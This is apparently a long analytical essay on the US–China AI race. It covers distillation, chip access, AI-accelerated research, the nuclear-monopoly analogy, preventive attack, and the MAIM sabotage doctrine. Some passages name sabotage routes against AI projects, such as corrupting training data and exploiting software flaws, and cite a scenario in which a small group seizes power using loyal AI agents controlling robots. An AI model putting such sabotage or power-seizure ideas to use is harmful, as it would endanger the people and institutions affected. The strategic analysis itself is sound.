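Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, has become the most disputed channel. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by 80,000 Hours, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap.

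*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) disputes this, arguing that training on a stronger model's answers gives a useful start but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. There is also some reason to doubt the estimates. If the gap in computing power implies a 13-month lag and distillation removes half of it, the remainder almost exactly matches the lag that evaluators measure. That leaves almost nothing for published research or the ideas of Chinese engineers to explain, so at least one of the estimates is probably too high.

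A test of the two views may be under way. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could lengthen China's lag to as much as nine months. If American companies shut out distillers and the lag barely changes, the sceptics will have been right.

Chinese companies get access to chips despite the controls. Some chips are less restricted models bought legally, and others are smuggled, but renting is the largest channel because American rules do not stop a Chinese company from using chips in a foreign data center. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers there. Enforcement can work, as when Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began to require export permits.

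Staff hired from another laboratory bring unpublished knowledge with them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian considers this a small advantage for China. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. These figures are better evidence of who will do the next round of research than of how much knowledge leaks, because one returning engineer can explain a method to a whole laboratory.

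Stealing the leader's model would be the fastest way to close a gap. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a single hard drive. The lag would fall to zero on the day of the theft, then grow again unless the thief could match the leader's next model, which would require chips and researchers.

Export controls and higher spending help lengthen a lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Yet Z.ai later released the open model that Barry places only six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking.

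Leaders can also keep their best models to themselves, so the lead in public models can understate the full lead. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and they withhold some for safety or commercial reasons. If American laboratories have models three months ahead of their public ones and Chinese laboratories have models one month ahead, a measured lag of six months means an actual lag of eight. The actual lag would be shorter than the measured one if a Chinese laboratory were withholding more than its American rivals, but that is less likely because Chinese laboratories tend to publish their best work.

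### AI that does AI research

The best argument for a lasting lead is that AI may take over AI research. Suppose a laboratory's newest model can do most of what its human researchers do. Before selling the model, the laboratory uses it to build the next one, which is an even better researcher. A rival six months behind has weaker models doing its research, and can run fewer copies of them if it has fewer chips, so it falls further behind each month.

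The same change would make it harder for rivals to catch up. Rivals cannot distill a model they cannot use. A laboratory whose research happens mostly inside its own data centers has less reason to publish and fewer staff who could leak its methods.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead, measured in progress at today's pace, and AI then doubles the leader's pace while the rival's stays the same. After one year, the leader would be 18 months ahead by the same measure, and the rival would need 18 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current level. But the backward-looking lag, the time since the leader was at the rival's current level, would have risen only from six months to nine, because the leader has been moving twice as fast. The usual estimates would therefore be slow to show that a leader was pulling away.

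How quickly a lead grows depends heavily on how much AI speeds up the leader's research. Aschenbrenner assumed a lead of one to three years when he claimed that a lead in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. Suppose a leader starts six months ahead, measured in months of progress at today's pace, and its rival continues at that pace. To get three years ahead, the leader would need five years if AI made its research 50% faster than the rival's, two and a half years at twice the rival's speed, and ten months at four times. The lead's growth depends only on the difference in speed, so it would grow more slowly if AI also sped up the rival's research.

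Evidence from 2026 does not show a leader pulling away. Anthropic tracks how its models affect its own research and reported no sustained twofold acceleration. On Epoch's index, the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Anthropic is judging its own work, and a straight line on a constructed scale is weak evidence of a constant pace of research. Still, neither source shows signs of the feedback the argument needs, in which better models speed up the research that produces the next ones.

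The year's largest jump in hacking ability is the best test of whether rivals can catch up. British testers counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, among the biggest advances they had seen, and warned that the lag they had measured might not predict how soon open models would match them. By late September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the researchers were warning about the model's weak safeguards, so they had some reason to stress its abilities. But Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, from a different organization, also suggests that the lead lasted less than a year.

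This evidence comes from a period in which people still directed most of the research. It is a much weaker guide to what would happen if they no longer did, and a twofold speed-up could begin inside a laboratory months before it appeared in any public benchmark.

### Planning without knowing

In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Myth of the AI Race*, Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under President Biden, argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve lasting technological dominance. If he is right, the chance of winning, *q*, is low whatever else happens, and neither government gives up a realistic prospect of lasting dominance by holding back.

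In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds that call for different policies, without assuming which one will come about. The worlds differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence or stays limited and uneven, whether rivals find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier.

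Restraint is in danger if superintelligence is built and rivals cannot easily copy it. If each of those conditions had a 50% chance and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. That is above the break-even chance of 20% for a prize worth 100 points, but a government would also have to be in the lead and turn that lead into control. If it gave each of those a 50% chance, the chance of all four, *q*, would be about 6%. The first two conditions are probably not independent, though, because AI that does research is the most likely route both to superintelligence and to a lead that rivals cannot copy.

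Kahl's view fits the lags of the past three years better. Sullivan and Feldman's approach is safer for a government that must decide before it knows whether those lags will continue, because it allows for the evidence to change. Useful signs of such a change would be a growing forward-looking gap, or a leader that stopped selling its best models while continuing to build them.

A government can misuse even an accurate estimate. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. That limit applies to a country that slows down alone. If China slowed down as well, the United States could slow down for more than six months and still keep a six-month lead.

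## Whether a lead can be turned into control

A government with a lasting AI lead still has to turn that lead into political control over its rival, a step called conversion. It might want the rival to give up a disputed reef, let inspectors into its data centers, stop working on advanced AI, or hand power to people the leading government prefers. A decisive advantage means being able to get all of these and keep them for good. A government could get the reef but fail to change who holds power, so conversion affects the size of the prize *W* as well as the chance of winning it.

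### Strength and nerve

Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to beat its enemy's army to do as it liked with the enemy's cities. Schelling saw that nuclear missiles remove this step, because a country that is losing on the battlefield can still destroy the winner's cities. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, compares contests between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger and more skilled side tends to win. He compares nuclear contests to auctions, in which the two sides bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

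In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy calls this a "balance of nerves" and traces the idea to Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis. In his example, the United States has a far larger economy and far better conventional forces than Russia, but when an issue matters enough to Moscow, Russia can always take steps that raise the risk of a nuclear exchange or an accident. This limits coercion. A leader can press a nuclear rival hard over trade, but pressing it over its territory or the survival of its government could start a war.

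Suppose a government gains *V* if it wins a dispute and loses *C* in a nuclear war. If it stands firm, there is a chance *p* of war, and otherwise the rival backs down. Standing firm has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*, and backing down has a value of zero, so the government should stand firm as long as *p* is below *V*/(*V* + *C*). Strategists call this limit the critical risk. As the danger rises, the side with the lower limit should give way first.

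### Two cities or twenty

The American government holds the opposing view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Supporters add that a rival will take American threats more seriously if it believes the United States could destroy most of the rival's weapons first.

The critical risk shows what the two sides disagree about. In this example, a country loses 1,000 points in a war that destroys twenty of its cities and 100 in one that destroys two. A reef is worth 10 points to the leader and 20 to the rival. Control over the rival's government is worth 100 to the leader, while keeping power is worth 1,000 to the rival's rulers, as much as they would lose in the larger war. In every case, a war would destroy twenty of the rival's cities.

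| Dispute | Leader's limit if it would lose twenty cities | Leader's limit if it would lose two | Rival's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disputed reef | 1% | 9% | 2% |
| Survival of the rival's government | 9% | 50% | 50% |

Without damage limitation, the rival outlasts the leader in both disputes. Cutting the leader's losses tenfold lets it outlast the rival in the dispute over the reef, but only draws it level in the dispute over the survival of the rival's government. A deeper cut would let it outlast the rival there too. But many academics think that any leader would treat the loss of even two cities as unacceptable, in which case the results in the middle column would be much like those in the column to its left.

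The two views imply different values for *W*. If a lead wins only reefs, it might raise the leader's yearly payoff from three points under joint restraint to four. *W* would then be 40 and the break-even chance about 59%. If damage limitation let the leader win most disputes that don't threaten the rival's survival, the payoff might be six points a year, and the break-even chance would fall to about 36%. Both break-even chances assume that the rival gives way without a fight. If the leader had to fight and lost two cities at 50 points each, the losses would cancel even a 100-point prize.

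A lead that wins only limited concessions gives the leader some reason to defect, but it does not create a last period, because the rival can still respond to the next breach.

### The American atomic monopoly

Between 1945 and August 1949 the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had none. This is the closest any great power has come to holding a decisive advantage over its main rival. The stockpile figures below come from records the American government declassified decades later.

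| Year | Atomic bombs | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Atomic attacks on Japan in August |
| 1946 | 9 | First American draft plans for an atomic war with the Soviet Union |
| 1947 | 13 | Joint Chiefs of Staff approve a plan for an early atomic campaign |
| 1948 | 50 | Soviet blockade of Berlin begins in June |
| 1949 | 170 | Blockade ends in May, first Soviet atomic test in August, Communist victory in China in October |

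The early numbers overstate what the United States could have done. Richard Rhodes found in his history *Dark Sun* that no American atomic bombs were ready for use in 1947, according to American Heritage's *Terrifying Peacekeeper*. Even a larger arsenal would not have settled a war quickly. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes the Harmon Report, a secret American assessment from 1949 of an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The report concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry without much affecting the public's will, and might unite the Soviet people against the United States. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

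The Soviet Union defied the United States even during the American nuclear monopoly. It cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but he supplied the city by air for almost a year instead of forcing a way through. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* lists other setbacks that shocked Truman, including Soviet domination of Eastern Europe and the Communist conquest of China. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet bomb program either, which caught up in four years. Vannevar Bush and General Leslie Groves, two leaders of the American wartime project, had expected that to take about twenty, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*.

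According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *The Real Lesson of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Martin Sherwin concludes that America's brief atomic advantage "produced no geopolitical gains". That may go too far, since Soviet forces did not attack the aircraft supplying Berlin and Stalin never invaded Western Europe. In 1950 American officials believed that their atomic superiority was inhibiting him. But according to Gentile, their own planning studies predicted that the Soviet Union would avoid a major war for several years anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the bomb contributed. More broadly, *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that after eight decades scholars still know far less than they should about how nuclear weapons shape world politics.

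If the monopoly helped protect Western Europe, it did so by deterring an attack. Making a rival give up something it already has is harder, and the United States got the Soviet Union to give up very little in these years.

### Why Washington did not strike

Some prominent people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. In a book reviewed in Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, the political scientist George Quester lists Winston Churchill, Groves and the mathematician John von Neumann among them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war, and would have carried out the threat, because he thought a one-sided nuclear war less terrible than a later one in which both sides had the bomb. Quester develops the same case in *Nuclear Monopoly*, that a war with a few crude atomic bombs might have prevented one with hydrogen bombs.

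Officials made similar arguments. A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States prepare to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the relevant paragraphs for the president's attention and did not try to discredit them. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the Navy, said publicly in August 1950 that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview and lost his post.

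The fullest official answer is a secret policy paper of April 1950, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. Its objections to war were of several kinds:

- An atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, and Soviet forces could still occupy most of Europe and Asia.
- Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive".
- People in other countries, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, so a satisfactory international order would be difficult to create afterwards.

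The paper also ruled out threatening an attack. It acknowledged that the United States could deliver a powerful blow, but said the country was "not prepared to threaten" the use of its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into acceptable agreements. Truman later wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace.

These sources may make the decision look easier than it was. Truman wrote with hindsight, and Gentile argues that Truman read the later idea of deterrence back into a period when planners were thinking about how to win. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* that the temptation to act before the Soviet arsenal grew influenced American strategy in the early 1950s more than the official rejections suggest.

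The comparison with AI depends heavily on which objection mattered most. If Washington held back because a strike wouldn't have worked, the case is little evidence of what a government would do if its strike would work. If it held back because Americans would not do such a thing, restraint might survive even a real decisive advantage. Quester takes the second view, arguing, in Blackwell's summary, that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. *NSC 68* gives both reasons, so it cannot show that the moral one would have been enough by itself. Botti's *Ace in the Hole* follows American leaders through crises from the Berlin blockade to Vietnam, and they did not use the bomb in any of them. By the mid-1950s their arsenal was far larger, but the Soviet Union could hit back.

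Quester's explanation would also reassure only one side. A Chinese official might doubt that American scruples would hold, and an American official who trusts those scruples has no equivalent reason to trust Beijing.

Quester also judged that a preventive war would have been far from a permanent solution to nuclear weapons. Soviet scientists would still have known how a bomb works, and to stop them building one the United States would have had to inspect or occupy an enormous hostile country. A state leading in AI would face the same task, because destroying a rival's data centers once does not give lasting control if the rival's engineers survive and can buy or make more chips.

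### Where the comparison with AI fails

In several ways, an AI leader would find control harder than the United States did in 1945. Stalin had no nuclear weapons then, while China now has about 600 warheads. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, but Chinese AI models trail American ones by months. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, everyone saw what had happened at Hiroshima, but neither side may be able to tell when a rival has reached superintelligence. American and British aircraft also collected radioactive dust that proved the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. If a rival doesn't know it has lost, it has no reason to obey the leader.

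The same article points out that the government owned the bomb project, while private companies build AI and release some of it for anyone to download. A leader would also have to keep control of the AI system, a problem that has no nuclear counterpart. Broadly useful technologies such as electricity have taken decades to spread through an economy, so even a very capable system might change the balance of power slowly.

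In other ways the atomic monopoly probably understates what an AI leader could do. The United States could not use the bomb to press small demands without threatening mass slaughter. Software could shut down a port for a day or read a rival's diplomatic messages, and a government might do either without the scruples that restrained Truman's. Fifty bombs were also too few to defeat the Soviet Union, while the most powerful AI that people imagine would improve every part of a country's forces at once. A report cited in the Modern War Institute article compares the power of a country that alone had superintelligence to that of the Spanish conquistadors over the Aztecs. The conquest was less one-sided than that comparison implies, because Cortés had only a few hundred Spaniards and won with the help of smallpox and many thousands of local allies.

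### Other evidence on coercion

In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied about 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to change its behavior. They reported that nuclear powers succeeded no more often than other states. They argue that a threat to use nuclear weapons for gain is hard to believe because using them would harm the attacker so much in other ways. Matthew Kroenig studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail, which supports the damage limitation view.

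Neither result is conclusive. There have been few nuclear crises, so judging the winner differently in two or three of them can change the result. Counting threats also misses cases in which a weaker state gives way before anyone threatens it, which would make nuclear powers look less successful than they are. Few of the cases, if any, involve a nuclear power that both sides knew could be disarmed, which is the position an AI leader would hope to have its rival in.

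North Korea is the clearest example of a weak state resisting stronger ones. It has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7% of America's, and Winter-Levy says that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over it. Yet they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that a country like this can deter invasion without a great-power ally in the nuclear age, whereas before 1945 it would have been nearly helpless without one. Winter-Levy describes the record of sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks against nuclear states as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

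He also points to wars against opponents without nuclear weapons. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority over its opponents in Vietnam and over the Taliban in Afghanistan, but it lost both wars after trying for about two decades to impose its political preferences. A state can therefore dominate the fighting and still fail to determine who governs.

Vietnam and Afghanistan are weaker evidence about the United States and China, however. Both wars mattered much less to Washington than a contest for world leadership would, and American leaders limited the fighting in Vietnam partly because they feared drawing in China and the Soviet Union. In Afghanistan, the Taliban lost Kabul within weeks in 2001, but the attempt to keep another government in place failed. The occupations of Germany and Japan after 1945 succeeded at that, but only after a total military defeat, which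 nuclear weapons now make very hard to inflict on a great power. An AI leader also might not want to govern its rival. If it only wanted to stop the rival from ever building a competing system, it would need a way to monitor laboratories and factories, which is less demanding than governing a population.

### What an AI leader would have that an occupier lacked

Those who expect AI to bring control reply that past occupiers failed because they depended on people. A rule of thumb in American counterinsurgency doctrine calls for at least 20 troops for every 1,000 inhabitants. For China's 1.4 billion people, that would be 28 million troops, more than 20 times the number of Americans on active duty. Robots could fill that gap without tiring, deserting or dying. AI could also read every message and track every face, which no secret police has had enough staff to do. Fearon cites a study of how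 a small group could seize power at home using an AI workforce that is loyal to one person and controls robots and drones. The same tools might also help a state control a foreign population.

This is a good reason not to rely on Vietnam and Afghanistan as guides. But robots and cameras have to be inside the rival's country to do any of this, and a nuclear power can make it too dangerous to send them. They would help a leader control a defeated rival far more than they would help it defeat one.

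Persuasion and cyberattack could work from outside a rival country. Fearon accepts that an AI able to brainwash a country's leaders, or persuade huge majorities of whatever its owner wanted, would overturn his argument. He thinks this fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. That could weaken a rival badly without making it obey, and it may make the rival more likely to make a dangerous mistake with its weapons. China's government already censors what its citizens can read online, which would make a foreign campaign harder there than in an open society. A cyberattack that cut off electricity could cause great suffering, but the rival could respond with nuclear threats, as it could to any other attempt to coerce it on a vital matter.

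The best reply from believers in a decisive AI advantage is that a leader may never need to strike. Pimpale points out that a country without retaliatory capacity would be at the mercy of whatever forces the aggressor had left. If both governments knew that one could disarm the other, the weaker side would have nothing to bargain with. It is doubtful that AI could find and destroy a great power's forces. If it could, the record of nuclear coercion would be much less reassuring, because nearly all of it comes from disputes in which the target could retaliate or the attacker could not destroy the target's forces.

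Even so, to frighten its rival with such a threat, the leader has to prove what it can do, and the proof may spoil the capability. Testing an atomic bomb in public did not help anyone defend against it. But a rival that is shown the positions of its own submarines can change how they hide, and one that is shown a way into its command network can repair the flaw. A leader could keep the capability secret and strike without warning, but then it would have to accept all the risks of a real attack.

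The leader also has to offer its rival something in return for giving way. A government will hand over a reef if it expects to be left alone afterwards. It has much less reason to give up its weapons or its AI laboratories, because after that nothing would protect it from the next demand. A leader that wants permanent control is asking its rival to give these up, and a rival that expects the demand may prefer to act while it still can.

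## What the side that expects to lose would do

A government that thinks it is about to lose can endanger restraint, as can one that thinks it can win. If it expects its rival to dominate it within a few years, it may prefer to fight now, while its chances are better. This would be a preventive attack, as distinct from a preemptive attack, in which the attacker believes the other side is about to strike.

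### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argued that one reason rational governments fight anyway is that a government growing stronger cannot commit itself to keeping today's bargain. It may sincerely offer its rival generous terms this year, but in a few years it will be able to demand better ones, and no court can enforce the original deal. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that this leads to war when power shifts far and fast. If power shifts slowly, the rising side can compensate its rival along the way.

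Suppose two governments share a stake worth one point a year, such as influence over a region. The declining government can attack now and win the whole stake for good with probability *w*₁. From next year its chance of winning falls to *w*₂. War costs it *c* points a year forever, and *d* is the discount factor. Attacking now is worth

(*w*₁ − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

If it waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole of this year's stake. After that, the rival gives it only what it could still gain by fighting, which is *w*₂ − *c* a year, or nothing if war would cost more than it could win. Waiting is worth

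1 + *d* × max(0, *w*₂ − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

With *d* at 0.9 and *w*₁ at 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Chance of winning later (*w*₂) | Cost of war (*c*) | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 2 | 1 | Attack |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 | Wait |
| 45% | 0.30 | 2 | 2.35 | Wait |

In the top row, the declining government attacks even though its rival has offered everything it can this year, because one good year does not make up for getting nothing in all the later ones. A cost of war above 0.4 would prevent the attack. In the bottom row, the cost of war is the same as in the top row, but the expected decline is too small to fight over.

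The declining government may also doubt that the shift will happen. Suppose it thinks its rival will pull ahead with probability *q*. If that happens, its own chance of winning falls to 10%; otherwise it stays at 50%. With *c* at 0.3, the declining government attacks if *q* is above about 44%. Its estimate of *q* may be much higher than the leader's own, so a leader that privately thinks it will never dominate can still provoke an attack.

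Nuclear weapons raise *c*, the cost of war, for both sides. If a war would destroy a country's cities, its cost could exceed the whole stake, and then even certain victory would not justify an attack. Nuclear weapons also limit what the rising side can demand later, but the example assumes it can take anything its rival won't fight for. The example therefore overstates the danger between two countries with secure second strikes. But a government might believe that AI will soon remove its second strike and the protection it provides. It might also find a way to attack that costs much less than a war.

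### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotaging a rival's AI project could be such an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to use sabotage and think the threat of it can keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to disable the project before it finishes. The rivals have a reason to do so because a system that escapes control threatens everyone, and one that stays under control threatens every country except its owner. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes MAIM as a forecast of how frightened governments will behave, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

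*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of possible attacks that starts with espionage and rises to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, then missile strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. The paper argues that missile strikes are probably unnecessary because sabotage is easy. It says a government needs only one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack to spy on most AI companies. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so a company may not notice sabotage. Burying a data center to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

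A decisive advantage threatens restraint because the winner need not fear a later response. Under MAIM, the rival responds before the win by trying to disable the project. Suppose a government gives itself a 30% chance of winning if nobody interferes, which is above the break-even chance of 20% for a prize worth 100 points. If it also thinks its rival has a 50% chance of disabling the project in time, its chance of winning, *q*, falls to 15%, and it does better to hold back.

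A rival's threat is more convincing if the rival believes in a decisive advantage. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists four points in the argument, and the first is that superintelligence leads to world domination. A government that doubted this would have little reason to risk a war over a data center. So the belief that tempts a leader to break restraint also makes its rival more likely to punish the attempt.

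Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, criticize the proposal. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their main objections:

- The threat isn't credible, because without nuclear weapons neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.
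- A country that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it, so the threat may not deter a fast racer.
- Both sides would watch each other with something close to paranoia, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The objection about credibility works better against missiles than against sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one giant project that satellites could easily see, like the government-run compound an American congressional commission has suggested, but American companies spread their work over many sites. Hackers can reach many sites without crossing a border, though victims can repair the damage. The model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. Iran replaced the machines and carried on. Sabotage therefore delays a project, and the attacker has to keep finding new ways in as the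 victim closes the old ones.

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already in conflict with the United States and did not hit American soil, so the attacks are weak evidence about whether a nuclear power would start a conflict this way.

The intelligence objection is harder to answer. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is making a real bid for dominance, and that spies notice 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. About five in six of their alarms would then be false. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly sabotage ordinary work. Its rival would have little reason to hold back, since it would suffer sabotage either way.

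Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this problem. They want governments to agree on what each step of the ladder means, to put large data centers far from cities, and to let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, so that neither side has to reveal its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that this is speculative. It also requires more cooperation than one would expect of a system that is supposed to work without a treaty.

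Whether a fast racer could escape punishment depends on the kind of attack. A newly trained superintelligence cannot shoot down a missile until somebody has built an interceptor, but it might secure its owner's networks within days. The punishment Hendrycks and colleagues describe relies mainly on cyberattacks.

Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on each side being ready to strike first. The comparison isn't exact, since sabotaging a training run kills nobody. But a government that finds foreign code in its data center may not know whether the intruder is trying to slow a training run or preparing for war.

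### Who is more likely to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask more broadly whether the AI race makes war more likely. They compare three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They keep this conclusion in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

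Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that the framework has four variables: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well the available forms of attack would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. In the worked example, the shift is the fall from *w*₁ to *w*₂ and the cost of attacking is *c*. A government that expects to fight eventually has more reason to fight early, because it cannot avoid the cost of war by waiting.

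Burdette and Demelash also find that an attack is more likely to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A leader can also fear the future, because it can expect to lose its advantage when its rival catches up. Suppose a leader would win a war with 80% probability now and 50% once its rival has the same AI. If its lead also cuts the cost of war to 0.2, attacking is worth 6 points and waiting 3.7. A leader may therefore have more to gain from attacking than a laggard, and better means to do it. If the rival can still retaliate and raise the cost above 0.7, the leader does better to wait.

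Leaders' beliefs matter at least as much as their position. In the passage Clark quotes, the RAND researchers find that an attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Clark points out that people who advise governments could make leaders more likely to attack by explaining how powerful AI may become, but would leave them unprepared by keeping quiet.

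Simulated crises provide some evidence of this effect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government after the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Unlike real leaders, though, the participants did not have to face the consequences of their advice.

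RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of research on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation, describes two possible effects of uncertainty about AGI. It could make the pressure to act especially strong, but leaders may also refuse to take great risks against a danger whose size and timing they can't judge. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but decided against it. China had no bomb then, so an attack would have been much less dangerous than it would be today.

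Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose reducing the temptation to attack rather than threatening to attack first. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterwards. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defenses against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid a disaster whichever way the race goes, not to win it or slow it. Mazarr similarly recommends spreading out and defending data centers, and having both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. He accepts that the countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, which is the problem Fearon identified.

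Their advice about data centers is nearly the opposite of MAIM's. Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to leave data centers exposed, and cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses so that each stayed open to retaliation. Protecting data centers is clearly better if nobody can win a decisive advantage, because it removes the reward for a first strike, but if somebody can, it also shields a country making a bid for dominance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could impose its will. The disagreement over protecting data centers is therefore largely about how high *q* could get.

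### Breakout time and response time

In arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a nuclear bomb after deciding to do so. The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year, so that other governments would have time to respond. In AI, breakout time is how long a leader needs to get beyond its rival's reach after starting a bid for dominance. Response time is how long the rival needs to notice the bid, decide what to do and act effectively.

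Fear of a response can restrain the leader only if its rival can respond before the leader breaks out. Suppose the leader needs 24 months to break out, while the rival needs 15 months to respond: six to notice, three to decide and six to act. The rival has nine months to spare. If AI triples the leader's speed, breakout takes eight months, and the rival's response comes seven months too late. Even if the rival noticed at once, it would be a month too late.

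Whether AI could speed up a bid this much depends on what the bid involves. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case in which automated research fits a decade of AI development into a year. A rival that needed six months to respond would miss what would now be five years of progress. But a leader that wanted to disarm its rival would also need satellites and interceptors, which take years to build.

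The rival therefore faces two deadlines. Pimpale argues that sabotaging the leader's training runs works only until the leader has the AI it needs. After that, the rival could still add missiles, attack satellites or threaten war until the leader finished building its weapons. Missing the first deadline would leave the rival with no way to avoid defeat only if software alone could defeat its forces, or if the leader could build its weapons faster than the rival could respond.

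Shortening the response time has its own dangers. A government can respond sooner by accepting weaker evidence. Suppose spies now catch 99% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 30% of ordinary years. With the same 2% chance of a real bid, about 15 in 16 alarms would be false. Deciding faster also means consulting fewer people. In RAND's game models, the possibility of a preemptive strike also made the competition less stable.

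### Answers short of an attack

A lagging government has options besides sabotage and war. Pimpale lists several, and the simplest is to build more weapons. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 independent targets had a 5% chance of destroying them all. Against 600 targets, its chance would be 0.2%. But extra weapons help less against a better attacker. At 99.9% per target, doubling the targets from 300 to 600 lowers the attacker's chance only from 74% to 55%. Pimpale thinks a larger arsenal would help only for a while, because he expects the leader's interceptors to become cheaper than its rival's missiles.

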